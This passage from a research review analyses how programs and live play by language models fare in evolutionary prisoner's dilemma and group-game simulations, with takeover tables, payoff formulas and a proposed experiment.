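The 2025 simulations had 100 runs each, so a result near 66% has a standard error of about five percentage points. GPT-4o's 66% is therefore consistent with both the calculated 61% and the starting share of 67%.

Qwen's programs show most clearly why aggression usually loses. Its aggressive programs always defect, and its cooperative ones start defecting in return almost immediately. With eight defectors and four reciprocators, a defector earns about 1 point a round from every opponent. A reciprocator also earns about 1 from each defector, but it earns 3 from each of the other three reciprocators.

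GPT-4o's aggressive programs do better because its cooperative ones are more lenient with them. An aggressive player earns 1.81 against another aggressive player, while a cooperative one earns 1.55. Aggression is therefore the better strategy once nearly everyone is aggressive, which makes it what biologists call evolutionarily stable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive programs are also stable, but by a much smaller margin. In a population of twelve, two non-aggressive players are enough for the non-aggressive strategy to earn more than the aggressive one.

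The small population also makes GPT-4o's programs look more dangerous than they are. Players do not play themselves, so when four of twelve are non-aggressive, each of those four has only three others of its own type to play. In a very large population with the same payoffs, aggression would spread only if it started above about 76% of players, so starting from the same 67% it would almost always disappear.

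### Ten models in four populations

Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the simulations for eight newer models, with 500 runs for each population. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of runs in which aggression took over under the Default, Prose and Refine prompts, in that order. Standard errors are up to five points in the first two rows, which come from the 2025 study, and up to 2.2 points in the others.

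| Model | Four of each | Four of each, noise | Eight aggressive | Eight aggressive, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14, 13, 19 | 16, 23, 28 | 66, 35, 49 | 59, 60, 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4, 14, 16 | 15, 17, 37 | 36, 41, 50 | 41, 61, 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2, 5, 23 | 24, 28, 29 | 12, 32, 59 | 60, 64, 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2, 24, 21 | 20, 40, 36 | 24, 65, 56 | 61, 77, 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14, 19, 27 | 31, 36, 32 | 36, 60, 62 | 63, 70, 66 |
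| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2, 12, 4 | 14, 31, 25 | 22, 46, 28 | 52, 66, 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9, 13, 16 | 42, 40, 38 | 37, 48, 44 | 75, 72, 74 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1, 14, 12 | 44, 31, 29 | 19, 36, 43 | 77, 67, 58 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2, 18, 13 | 28, 31, 25 | 17, 57, 38 | 59, 63, 55 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8, 21, 23 | 35, 41, 35 | 45, 70, 55 | 72, 80, 66 |

Without noise, aggression was at a disadvantage in nearly every population. It took over less often than its starting share in all 30 balanced populations and in 29 of the 30 where it began with a majority. The exception was GLM-5.1 under Prose, where aggression took over 70% of the time. Its cooperative programs lost heavily to its aggressive ones, so even at the start, with eight aggressive players, an aggressive player scores 19.17 and a cooperative one 18.34.

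Aggressive strategies can still take over despite their disadvantage. When they started as the majority, they took over in more than half of the runs for nine of the 30 combinations of model and prompt. The Default prompt gave the best protection for most of the newer models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, asking the model to criticise and rewrite its strategies raised takeovers from 12% to 59%. But its rewritten aggressive programs cooperate most of the time, so a population of them is much less harmful than the word "aggressive" implies. Two of them earn 2.43 points a round against each other, compared with 1.00 for two of the aggressive programs it wrote with the Default prompt.

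Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the individual laboratory matters more than whether it is Chinese or Western. In balanced populations under the Default prompt, aggression took over in 5.0% of runs on average for both groups of models, but the four Chinese models ranged from 1% to 9%. Four of the six pairwise differences between these four were statistically significant. The August study groups Kimi and Qwen as resistant to aggression and DeepSeek and GLM as prone to it. This grouping doesn't hold under the Prose prompt, where DeepSeek had the fewest aggressive takeovers in the balanced population and Kimi had more than DeepSeek when the majority was aggressive.

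The 500 runs measure only how one set of programs behaves, so the significance tests do not show how a new set from the same model would do. The formula can often calculate the behavior of the tested set from the payoffs.

### Why noise favours aggression

Aggression took over more often with noise than without it in all 30 balanced populations and in 29 of the 30 with an aggressive majority. Willis and colleagues attribute this to noise hiding aggression.

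The 2025 study's own payoffs suggest a simpler effect. Noise made aggression less of a disadvantage, but aggressive programs still never earned more than cooperative ones against the same type of opponent. With noise, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rewritten programs in a balanced population scored 22.37 if aggressive, 22.63 if cooperative and 23.32 if neutral. When scores are this close, takeovers depend mostly on luck, and each attitude wins a share of runs close to its share of the starting population. Aggression won 37% of those runs, which is within sampling error of its one-third starting share.

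The same reasoning explains the one case where noise reduced aggressive takeovers. For GPT-4o's Default programs, an aggressive majority scored about the same as the others without noise. With noise, it scored 19.28 points against their 21.28 and 21.19, and its takeovers dropped from 66% to 59%.

Luck cannot explain all of the newer results. With noise, Qwen's aggressive Default programs took over in 44% of balanced runs and DeepSeek's in 42%, both about four standard errors or more above a third. Starting from a majority, they reached 77% and 75%. These aggressive players must have had a real advantage. In total, nine of the 30 noisy populations with an aggressive majority ended above 67%. (The text of Zúñiga Bolívar's May paper counts two such cases among its twelve, but its table shows a third, Gemini 3.1 Pro under Prose at 70%.)

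Some of the change may come from the programs instead of the noise. For the newer models, Zúñiga Bolívar generated a separate set of "noise-aware" programs for the noisy matches, so both the programs and the game changed when Qwen jumped from 1% to 44%. Running both sets in both games would separate the two causes.

The May paper also tests whether newer models cope better with noise. It measures the fall in cooperative takeovers, which averages 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But that fall can include runs lost to neutral players, who behave almost identically to cooperative ones. Aggressive takeovers rise more for the newer model, by an average of 17 points compared with 12 for the older one, though that difference isn't statistically clear either.

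### Counting cooperative wins

Both follow-up studies report how often the cooperative attitude won more runs than either of the others in the balanced population without noise. In the May paper, it did so for ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. In the August paper, it did so for six of twelve with Chinese models, which the paper compares with "9 of 12" for Western ones. That figure comes from the first version of the May paper, before completing the missing Gemini programs raised the count to ten. With ten, the August paper's statistical test gives a p-value of 0.08 instead of 0.21, so the difference is still not significant.

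The number of combinations each attitude wins means little, because some wins are very narrow. Claude Sonnet 4.6's Default programs, for example, count as a neutral win because neutral players won four more runs out of 500. The gap between two attitudes' shares of 500 runs has a standard error of about four percentage points, and the cooperative and neutral shares differ by more than twice that in only five of the 24 combinations. The cooperative attitude leads in all five, most clearly for GPT-5.4 Mini under Refine, where cooperative players took over in 70% of runs and neutral players in 26%.

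When two attitudes behave alike, chance decides which one wins, so each should win about half the time, or six times out of twelve. The combined share of cooperative and neutral wins is a better summary, and without noise it was at least 73% in every balanced population.

### Groups instead of pairs

Reciprocity works well in these simulations because each match involves only two players. In 2026, Willis and colleagues tested larger groups in the public goods, collective-risk and common-pool games, with 512 programs per model and attitude.

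The public goods game shows the difference most easily. If each player's endowment is one unit and the pot is multiplied by $k$ before all $n$ players split it, a player earns

$$(1 - c_i) + \frac{k}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if player $i$ contributes and 0 if not. With $k = 2$, everyone earns 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But whatever the others do, a player who keeps its unit earns exactly one more than a contributor in the same group.

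The researchers filled groups of 4 to 256 players with different mixtures of one model's collective and selfish programs. They measured welfare as a percentage of the most the group could have earned. Welfare fell for all three models as the selfish share grew, but in different ways.

In the public goods game, welfare collapsed among programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini when the share of collective programs fell to around 40%. Groups made up mostly of GPT's selfish programs earned close to the minimum. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's programs kept fairly high welfare even when none were collective, because its selfish programs opened by cooperating much more often than the other models' selfish programs.

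The code of GPT's two typical programs shows how such a collapse can happen. The collective program cooperates in the first round and continues as long as at least half the group, including itself, cooperated in the previous round. The selfish program defects at first and starts cooperating after at least half of the others have cooperated for two rounds, as long as that number isn't falling. In a group of 64 with 32 collective players, the collective players keep cooperating, the selfish players join them in round 3, and everyone cooperates until the selfish players defect in the last round. With only 31 collective players, fewer than half the group cooperates in round 1, so nobody cooperates after that. The real sets of programs are more varied, so their decline begins at a somewhat different point and is less abrupt.

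Groups that mixed collective and selfish programs did best in the collective-risk game, where contributions are wasted once half the players have contributed. High welfare required about 40% collective programs with Claude, 45% with GPT and 50% with Gemini, and welfare fell again when nearly all the programs were collective. Groups with a selfish majority did worse as they grew.

In the common-pool game, where players harvest from a shared stock that regrows, group size mattered most for Gemini's programs. Its groups of four did well with any mixture of programs, but in groups of 64, even a group made up entirely of collective programs reached only half of the possible welfare. Claude's and GPT's collective programs did well at every size, so Gemini's problem was not inherent in the game. Gemini would have ranked as the safest of the three in a test with only four players.

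### Imitation among 512 users

The researchers then let 512 simulated users choose both a model and an attitude. In each generation, users played several games in groups and compared their results. Each user $i$ looked at one other user $j$, picked at random, and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\pi_j - \pi_i)}},$$

where $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are their normalised scores and $\beta$ is the strength of selection. If the scores are equal, the chance of copying is 50%. If the other user is ahead by 1, it is 73% at the main setting of $\beta = 1$, 56% at 0.25 and 98% at 4. Each user's model and attitude also had a 0.25% chance per generation of changing at random, so no type could disappear for good. Anyone who changed drew a new program from the matching set.

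This process does not end in a takeover. The researchers ran it for 2,000 generations, repeated it 100 times, and averaged the results over the last 100 generations. The table lists them for $\beta$ = 0.25, 1 and 4, in that order.

| Game | Group size | Collective users | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 53%, 40%, 18% | 71%, 65%, 49% |
| Public goods | 64 | 23%, 11%, 4% | 19%, 4%, 1% |
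| Collective risk | 4 | 26%, 18%, 24% | 67%, 57%, 56% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 24%, 9%, 3% | 26%, 23%, 24% |
| Common pool | 4 | 61%, 56%, 12% | 83%, 91%, 94% |
| Common pool | 64 | 36%, 19%, 6% | 24%, 15%, 8% |

In groups of 64, most users ended up selfish and welfare was low in all three games, at every strength of selection. At the main setting, GPT's selfish programs made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game. These programs had some of the worst results when they played each other, but users copied them because they earned more than the other programs in their groups.

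Small groups did better but were not always less selfish, so the attitude in the prompt is a poor substitute for measuring the outcome. Random changes alone would keep half the users collective, and at the main setting only the four-player common-pool game ended with more than half. Under strong selection in that game, 88% of users were selfish, yet welfare still reached 94%. Nearly all of them used Gemini, whose selfish programs harvest sustainably in small groups.

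### Why pairs and groups end differently

In pairs, selection mostly worked against aggression, but in groups of 64 it produced selfish populations and low welfare. Zúñiga Bolívar notes this tension and leaves open whether the selection method or population size explains it.

Population size is an unlikely explanation. With GPT-4o's payoffs, a larger population of players who meet in pairs would make it harder for aggression to take over. In the imitation study, the population was 512 users whether they played in groups of four or 64, yet the outcomes were very different.

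Group size matters more because it determines how much a player's own behaviour affects what others do. Against tit-for-tat, a player's own moves determine whether the match is cooperative. In a group, its contribution makes a difference only if the others are close to the point where cooperation holds or collapses. Suppose 40% of a large population uses GPT's typical collective program and everyone else uses its typical selfish one. In a random group of four, there is a 43% chance that exactly one of a player's three partners is collective, so that the player's own attitude determines whether cooperation lasts. In a group of 64, exactly 31 of the other 63 must be collective, which has about a 3% chance. In the other 97% of groups, a collective player only gives up points.

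Willis and colleagues offer group selection as a related explanation. Small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective players by chance, and their success can outweigh the losses of collective players elsewhere. The researchers also increased the games per generation from four to 16, which makes a collective player less likely to meet only other collective players. The results hardly changed, so lucky runs of good partners do not seem essential.

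Anonymity weakens reciprocity further. Players see how many others cooperated but not which ones, so they can punish a defector only by defecting against the whole group. With $k = 2$ and 64 players, withdrawing a contribution lowers every other player's payoff by about 0.03 units, whether or not that player contributed. In the two-player game, retaliation affects only the defector and can take away 4 of its 5 points. Anonymity can't be the whole explanation, because the groups of four were anonymous too. Telling players which others had contributed, while keeping the groups at 64, would measure its effect.

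The rule for copying also affects the results. In the imitation study, stronger selection usually left fewer collective users. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports a similar effect in simulated selection among simple rules, where larger payoffs strengthen selection until constant defectors take over almost completely. The Moran process in the two-player studies depends only on the ratios between scores, so multiplying every payoff by ten would change nothing, but adding a constant would change the results. If every match paid an extra 10 points a round, GPT-4o's balanced scores would be 132.83 for aggressive players and 137.16 for cooperative ones, and aggression would take over nearly a third of the time instead of 14%. The takeover percentages therefore depend on where the payoff scale starts, even though the starting point has no effect on how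 anyone should play.

The copying rule cannot explain the difference between small and large groups, because both used the same rule. It may explain part of the difference between the imitation study and the two-player studies, but the two-player studies also used different models and asked for aggressive programs instead of selfish ones. Nobody has yet run the two-player programs under the copying rule.

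## Whether writing a strategy measures a different skill from playing

Writing a strategy and playing live arguably depend on mostly different abilities. If so, it isn't safe to infer that a model that writes retaliatory programs will also retaliate when it plays live. The table breaks the two tasks into steps.

| Step | Playing one move at a time | Writing a program |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Read the history correctly in every round | Foresee the situations that could arise |
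| Plan | Choose a plan | Choose a plan |
| Execution | Apply the plan correctly in every round | Turn the plan into code once |
| Change | Revise the plan if it is failing | Not possible once the match has started |

If this breakdown is right, writing a strategy and playing the game share only the choice of a plan. A model could be good at one and bad at the other, and a ranking of models as program writers would not predict their ranking as players.

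Small mistakes in execution can have large effects in this game. Suppose a model intends to play tit-for-tat but makes the wrong move 1% of the time. It has only a 13% chance of playing 200 rounds without a mistake. Against a tit-for-tat opponent, its mistakes start cycles of retaliation, and on average it would cooperate on about 71% of its moves. A correct program with the same plan would always cooperate against that opponent. A researcher comparing the two rates could easily conclude that the model is more cooperative when it writes a strategy than when it plays, although its plan is the same in both cases.

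Coding mistakes differ from mistakes in live play because a bug affects every match in which the relevant situation comes up. A single program can therefore be perfect or badly broken, while live play tends to show a model's average reliability.

### Reading the history

Earlier models sometimes failed to notice during live play that an opponent was copying them. A program can check for this exactly by comparing each of the opponent's moves with its own move from the previous round.

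In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) measured how much writing code helps language models answer questions about a game. In their version of Battleship, one player asks yes-or-no questions about hidden ships and another, who can see the whole board, answers them. They collected 931 questions from games between people and gave them to 15 language models, along with the board and the earlier dialogue. Each model either answered directly or wrote a short Python program to work out the answer.

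Writing code raised accuracy by 13.2 percentage points on average, and by 14.7 points when the model also reasoned step by step. Using both methods, GPT-4.1 improved from 75.2% to 90.9% and Claude 4 Opus from 86.8% to 94.4%. People answered 92.5% of the questions correctly.

This is good evidence that code helps models extract facts from a record of play, but in this test someone else had already decided which fact mattered. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a model has to decide whether to look at the score, the last move or the opponent's overall cooperation rate, and code doesn't make that decision easier.

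In another part of the study, the researchers supplied decision rules that sampled many possible boards and used those samples to choose questions and shots. With these rules, Llama 4 Scout's win rate against people rose from 8% to 82%. Reliable execution of a good plan can evidently make a weak model strong, but the researchers designed this plan, so the result doesn't show whether the model could have come up with it.

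A model can benefit from code without writing its strategy in advance. A live player that can run a few lines of Python each round could count defections as accurately as a pre-written program. Some of the advantage of writing a strategy may therefore come from using code to do the calculations.

### Knowing the right move and playing it

A model can also read the situation correctly, work out what to do, and then do something else. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured this with Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google. The model had 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible from a row of buttons, each with a different average reward. It had to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

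A standard algorithm for this problem gives each button a score, which is its average reward so far plus a bonus for having been tried rarely, and presses the button with the highest score. Schmied and colleagues asked the model to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores, and act on them. In 87% of cases its calculation identified the right button. Even when it did, the model usually pressed the best button it had already tried (58%) and pressed the right one only 21% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%.)

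The experiment comes close to having one model both write a strategy and play it. The model had already written out the algorithm, so a computer running a correct version would have pressed the right button every time. The model's failure to do so occurred entirely in carrying out the algorithm, which a program would have done for it.

The failure was also fairly specific, in that Gemma2 27B could choose well between familiar options but rarely tried unfamiliar ones. When the researchers had it try every button at the start, it nearly matched the algorithm. A similar failure to explore in the prisoner's dilemma might stop a player from offering cooperation after a long run of mutual defection, but Schmied and colleagues did not test such games. They also tested only small and medium-sized models, which are now old.

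Singh (2026), in *Scaffolding the Strategist*, looked for the same gap in Hotelling competition, an economic problem in which two cafés choose where to locate and what to charge, and customers weigh price against distance. Singh gave GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini eight questions about such markets and had GPT-5.2 grade 720 answers. For the three questions that required inferring hidden facts from market data, GPT-5.2 also recorded whether each answer identified the right principle and whether it applied it correctly.

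Each model gave 27 answers to these three questions without extra guidance. GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle in 8 of them (29.6%) and applied it correctly in none. The newer GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, identified it in 10 (37.0%) and applied it correctly in 5 (18.5%).

Singh reports that one kind of guidance closed GPT-5-mini's gap between identifying the right principle and reaching the right result. The prompt told the model to state its principles, then make predictions, then decide. Both rates came to 7 out of 27, but this was partly because the model identified the right principle less often than before. The paper's table still lists a gap of 14.8%, or 4 answers. If those 4 answers identified the principle but failed to apply it, then 4 of the 7 answers that reached the right result did so without identifying the principle.

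The models in this study answered written questions and did not compete in a market. "Carrying out" a strategy meant finishing a calculation, and a strategy writer may also have to do this when setting a threshold or the length of a punishment. Singh's results therefore show that knowing a principle is different from using it, but they do not show that writing a program avoids the problem.

### Newer models

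*Cooperation Without Adaptation* provides evidence from current models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. In its game, six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool per round for ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, everyone risks losing the units they kept.

In separate queries, the researchers asked the five models which of two plans had the higher average payoff. One was to contribute 2 units every round and reach the target, which leaves 20 units for certain. The other was to contribute nothing and miss the target, which leaves 40 units if the disaster doesn't happen. At a 10% risk of disaster, the second plan is worth 36 units on average, and at a 90% risk it is worth 4. Several models ranked the plans correctly at different risks but contributed about the same amount whatever the risk.

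This looks like the gap that Schmied and colleagues found, but the original prompt never told the models to maximise their own payoff. A model might be able to identify the plan with the higher payoff and still choose to contribute. When the researchers told the models that only the player's own payoff mattered, most contributed less at zero risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and its fair share at high risk. The other results are harder to explain by a preference for helping the group, though some models may still have given weight to fairness.

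When playing with partners that followed fixed rules, two models also kept contributing after the outcome was certain. The prompt listed every contribution but did not give the running total, so the models may have lost track of it. A program can add up the contributions without error and stop contributing once the outcome is certain, provided its author thought to include that rule.

The gap between knowing and doing therefore seems to be smaller but still present in newer reasoning models. The evidence comes from different games, and none of these studies measured the gap in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

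### What writing actually tests

Writing a strategy overlaps with playing more than the breakdown implies. The prompts for written strategies often cover some of what the model would otherwise have to foresee, and a separate converter can turn the plan into code. The model's remaining task is mostly to choose a plan, which live play also requires.

A model playing turn by turn may not have a plan to execute. Its prompt typically lists past moves but not its earlier reasoning. If it decided in round 3 to punish for two rounds, in round 4 it has to reconstruct that decision from the past moves. A model that switches between reasonable plans can therefore look like it is executing one plan badly. Keeping its earlier reasoning in the prompt would help distinguish these cases.

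### Tournaments played one move at a time

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports the largest evolutionary tournaments of live play. Its seven tournaments produced almost 32,000 moves, each with a written reason. In the first six, two copies of a Google model and two of an OpenAI model played against two copies each of ten standard strategies. Each tournament had five round-robin phases, and after each phase, strategies with above-average scores gained copies and others lost them.

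The models were given the payoffs, the history and the chance that the match would end after each round, and were prompted to maximise their total score. The older models were Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newer ones were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. The table shows how often each model cooperated and how many copies of it remained in the final phase.

| Tournament | Google cooperation | OpenAI cooperation | Final copies (Google, OpenAI) |
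|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% chance of ending | 63% | 81% | 2, 2 |
| Older models, 25% | 47% | 80% | 2, 2 |
| Newer models, 10% | 85% | 88% | 2, 3 |
| Newer models, 25% | 77% | 87% | 2, 2 |
| Newer models, 75% | 2% | 96% | 16, 0 |
| Newer models, 10%, with a random player added each phase | 84% | 87% | 3, 2 |

The OpenAI model cooperated more in every tournament, but this mattered most when the match had a 75% chance of ending after each round. Under that condition, cooperating with a grim-trigger opponent earns an average of 4 points per match, while defecting from the start earns 5.33. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always defected and took over most of the population. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than it had in longer matches and died out.

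GPT-4o mini's written reasons help to locate its mistake. In one response, it noted the 75% chance of ending, then argued that cooperating could build trust for later rounds. It had read the prompt correctly, and its move followed from its conclusion. The error was in the plan, so a program written by the same model might well have repeated it.

In the seventh tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku played each other, a random player, and a program that guesses which of four simple strategies it faces and plays the best reply. All three models cooperated on more than 92% of moves. Starting from four copies each, Gemini and the guessing program ended with six, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three. The guessing program also grew fastest, from two copies to seven, in the newer models' first tournament with a 10% chance of the match ending after each round. A program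 written in advance can therefore adapt to its opponent at least as successfully as these models did, if its author has anticipated the right kinds of opponent.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each set of conditions only once, so a difference of one or two copies means little. They say the models have distinct "strategic fingerprints", which they measured by how often each model cooperated after each outcome of the previous round. After being exploited, GPT-4o mini cooperated 16% of the time in the first tournament with the newer models and 47% in the seventh. Gemini's rate rose from 3% to 9%. Payne and Alloui-Cros take Gemini's more cooperative play as evidence that it recognised more sophisticated opponents.

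A fixed rule could produce the same kind of change. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. Against a constant defector, it is exploited in the first two rounds and cooperates after the first but not the second, so its measured forgiveness is 50%. In a field where defections are isolated, the same strategy would always cooperate after a defection, and its measured forgiveness would be 100%. To show that a model adapts to its field, researchers would have to compare its moves in different fields after the same full history.

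*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* tested live play against many more strategies, 240 in all. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round, and the researchers repeated each pairing 20 times. They report that the language models did at least as well as the best classical strategies and were generally nice, provocable and generous.

The comparison relies heavily on matches won and on how far the models finished ahead of their opponents. These are poor measures for this game, as tit-for-tat's record showed. The study does not name the models it tested, so nobody can compare their play with programs written by the same models.

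### Changing the plan during a match

Turn-by-turn play lets a model respond to something it did not expect. *Collaboration and Conflict* tested this by changing the opponent's strategy mid-match. According to the study's table, the best model took an average of 3.7 rounds to adjust, while ten human participants took 5.4.

These numbers are hard to rely on. The paper says elsewhere that the models adapted more slowly than people. The table also gives the model an average payoff of 4.25 against opponents that kept the same strategy, with cooperation on 81.4% of moves, but under the study's payoffs a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.37 points a round. The payoff column must therefore contain an error or use an unexplained scale.

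Current systems seem to have difficulty learning from one game to the next. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) had people and language agents play three games repeatedly, with the agents able to store lessons from earlier games. One was a small version of Othello, in which beginners often choose the move that flips the most discs even when it leaves them in a weak position. People gradually made fewer of these short-sighted choices, while the agents' improvements were often erratic and temporary.

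Playing live differs from writing a strategy in that a player can revise its plan during the game, though this may not help much if it revises badly. A program can also contain rules for changing its behaviour, but it can't respond to a situation its author never considered, so a good live player should have the advantage there.

### The same models as players and writers

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Matches in the cooperation games usually lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated their length. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A few of these models also wrote programs for Zúñiga Bolívar's tournaments, which allows at least a rough comparison between playing directly and writing a strategy.

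Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to behave similarly when it plays and when it writes a strategy. In Affonso's games, it cooperated 91.7% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.1% of the time after its opponent defected, which is close to tit-for-tat. The cooperative programs it wrote also behaved much like tit-for-tat.

Gemini 3.1 Pro may defect in the last round both when it plays and when it writes a strategy. Its cooperation rate in Affonso's games dropped to 0.0% in the tenth and final round. Its cooperative programs averaged 2.998 points a round against each other over 1,000 rounds, which is exactly what two programs earn if they cooperate for 999 rounds and both defect in the last. A few programs that defect more often could produce the same average, so confirming this would require reading the code.

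GPT-4o gave different results when it answered separate questions and when it wrote programs, although both methods ask for decisions in advance. Its answers to Pal and colleagues' questions amounted to grim trigger, which can cooperate at most once more than its opponent in any match, or 0.1 percentage points more over 1,000 rounds. But GPT-4o's cooperative programs cooperated with its aggressive ones 11 points more often than the aggressive ones did in return, and the published scores imply a difference of about 14 points for its neutral programs. Many of the programs must have been more forgiving than grim trigger.

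These comparisons are less informative because live play gives inconsistent results, even for the same model. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated on 85% of moves in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament where matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, but on 28.5% in Affonso's games. GPT-4o mini's rates were 88% and 50%. The two studies used different opponents and rules for ending a match, and Affonso's figures appear to include other cooperation games.

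Llama 3.3 70B varied even more. It cooperated in every round of Pal and colleagues' ten-round games, including those with a known end. In Affonso's study, it cooperated 14.3% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22.2% after its opponent defected. When results differ this much between two live experiments, a difference between a model's live play and its written program could easily come from the prompt or the opponents.

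### Whether providers rank alike

If cooperation depended mainly on which provider trained the model, the providers should rank in roughly the same order whatever the task. The first two rows below come from Affonso's live games. The others show programs from the 2026 study by Willis and colleagues and from Zúñiga Bolívar's May study.

| Task | Cooperation rates, highest first |
|---|---|
| Live play, older small models | GPT-4o Mini 50%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 8% |
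| Live play, newer small models | Gemini 3 Flash 57%, Claude Haiku 4.5 39–40%, GPT-5 Mini 6% |
| Collective programs, public goods game | Claude Haiku 4.5 68%, GPT-5.4 Mini 67%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 39% |
| Selfish programs, public goods game | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 14%, GPT-5.4 Mini 9%, Claude Haiku 4.5 8% |
| Aggressive programs against cooperative ones, prisoner's dilemma | Gemini 3.1 Pro 63%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 30%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 9%, GPT-5.4 Mini 3% |

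No provider holds the same rank across all the comparisons. Among live players, OpenAI's small models were more cooperative than Google's in the older generation and much less cooperative in the newer one. Among written programs, Google's ranked last with prompts for collective strategies and first with prompts for selfish ones.

This doesn't show that writing and playing are different skills, because the order also changes within each method. The models also differ, with GPT-5 Mini playing live and GPT-5.4 Mini writing programs, and Affonso's results suggest that cooperation can change a great deal between versions. The frontier models in that study also completed only one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

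The attitude in the prompt also complicates the comparison, because Affonso's players received the rules without being asked to be selfish or collective. Neutral programs are the natural match, but nearly every model's neutral programs cooperated with each other almost all the time, so their results barely differ between providers. Live play varied widely. This contrast might mean that models agree on what a good strategy is but differ in how they act. It might equally arise because the neutral programs played 1,000-round matches against each other, while the live models played ten rounds against a mixture of opponents.

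### The case for a single disposition

A model could have one general tendency, such as reciprocating or avoiding conflict, that shapes both its moves and its programs. Training could produce such a tendency by rewarding cooperative language of all kinds. If so, live play would still measure the same tendency as written programs, though errors in reading and execution would make it harder to observe.

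Claude Sonnet 4.6's results fit this view, as does GPT-4o mini's mistake at a 75% chance of ending, which came from the plan. Models asked to be selfish or exploitative also usually become less cooperative, whether they write programs or answer questions about individual moves. But tit-for-tat is so well known that a model might produce it from memory in both tasks, without any general tendency to reciprocate.

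A weak correlation between the two methods would not refute the single-disposition view either. Random error in each measurement lowers the correlation that researchers observe:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_W R_L},$$

where $R_W$ and $R_L$ are the reliabilities of the written and live measurements, meaning the share of the variation between models that would reappear if researchers repeated the test. If both reliabilities were 0.6, two perfect indicators of the same disposition would have an observed correlation of only 0.6. Neither method has a published reliability of this kind. Researchers could estimate both by generating a second set of programs and repeating the live matches with the same prompts.

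Some models correctly state which choice has the higher payoff but don't make it. This is the strongest reason to doubt that a single disposition governs both the programs a model writes and its live play. The program could follow the model's stated judgement while its live play follows a habit. Existing studies can't show how often this happens because they changed the task, the prompt and the opponents together.

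### An experiment that would separate them

A direct test would have the same model write a program, play live without seeing the program, and play live with the program in view and an instruction to follow it. Every prompt would specify the same rules, payoffs, match length and attitude.

Comparing whole matches would be misleading because a single different move can change everything that follows. The researchers should instead take a fixed set of histories $H$ and find the probability of cooperation after each one. Let $W(h)$ be the program's probability, $L(h)$ the live model's, and $V(h)$ the live model's with the program in view. The average disagreement between any two conditions $X$ and $Y$ is

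$$D(X,Y) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} |X(h) - Y(h)|.$$

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| $L$ is close to $W$ | The model follows much the same plan in both tasks |
| $L$ differs from $W$, but $V$ is close to $W$ | The model can follow its program but chooses another plan when playing |
| $L$ and $V$ both differ from $W$ | The model cannot follow its program, or does not want to |

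To explain the last result, the researchers could ask the model which move the program would make, without asking it to play. If the model named the correct move and then played a different one, misreading the code or the history would not be the cause.

The histories need to include unexpected defections, long runs of mutual defection, and accidental changes to the model's own moves. Including some histories from the program's own games against standard opponents would also help, since a model may behave strangely when the prompt attributes moves to it that it would never have made.

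The model should also write more than one program. With 25, the researchers could compare how often the programs differ from each other with how often they differ from live play. If two programs by the same model typically differ on 15% of histories, a 15% difference between a program and live play is not evidence that writing a strategy leads to different choices than playing does.

This experiment would be small. With 200 histories, asking the model about each one ten times in the live condition would take 2,000 queries. Showing it each of its 25 programs with every history would take another 5,000. The total of 7,000 queries is less than a quarter of the number of moves that Payne and Alloui-Cros collected.

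A useful fourth condition would let the live player run code. If its moves then matched its program, the original difference probably came from errors in counting or applying rules. If they still differed, the researchers could show the model its own earlier reasoning in each round, to test whether it had been forming a new plan every time.
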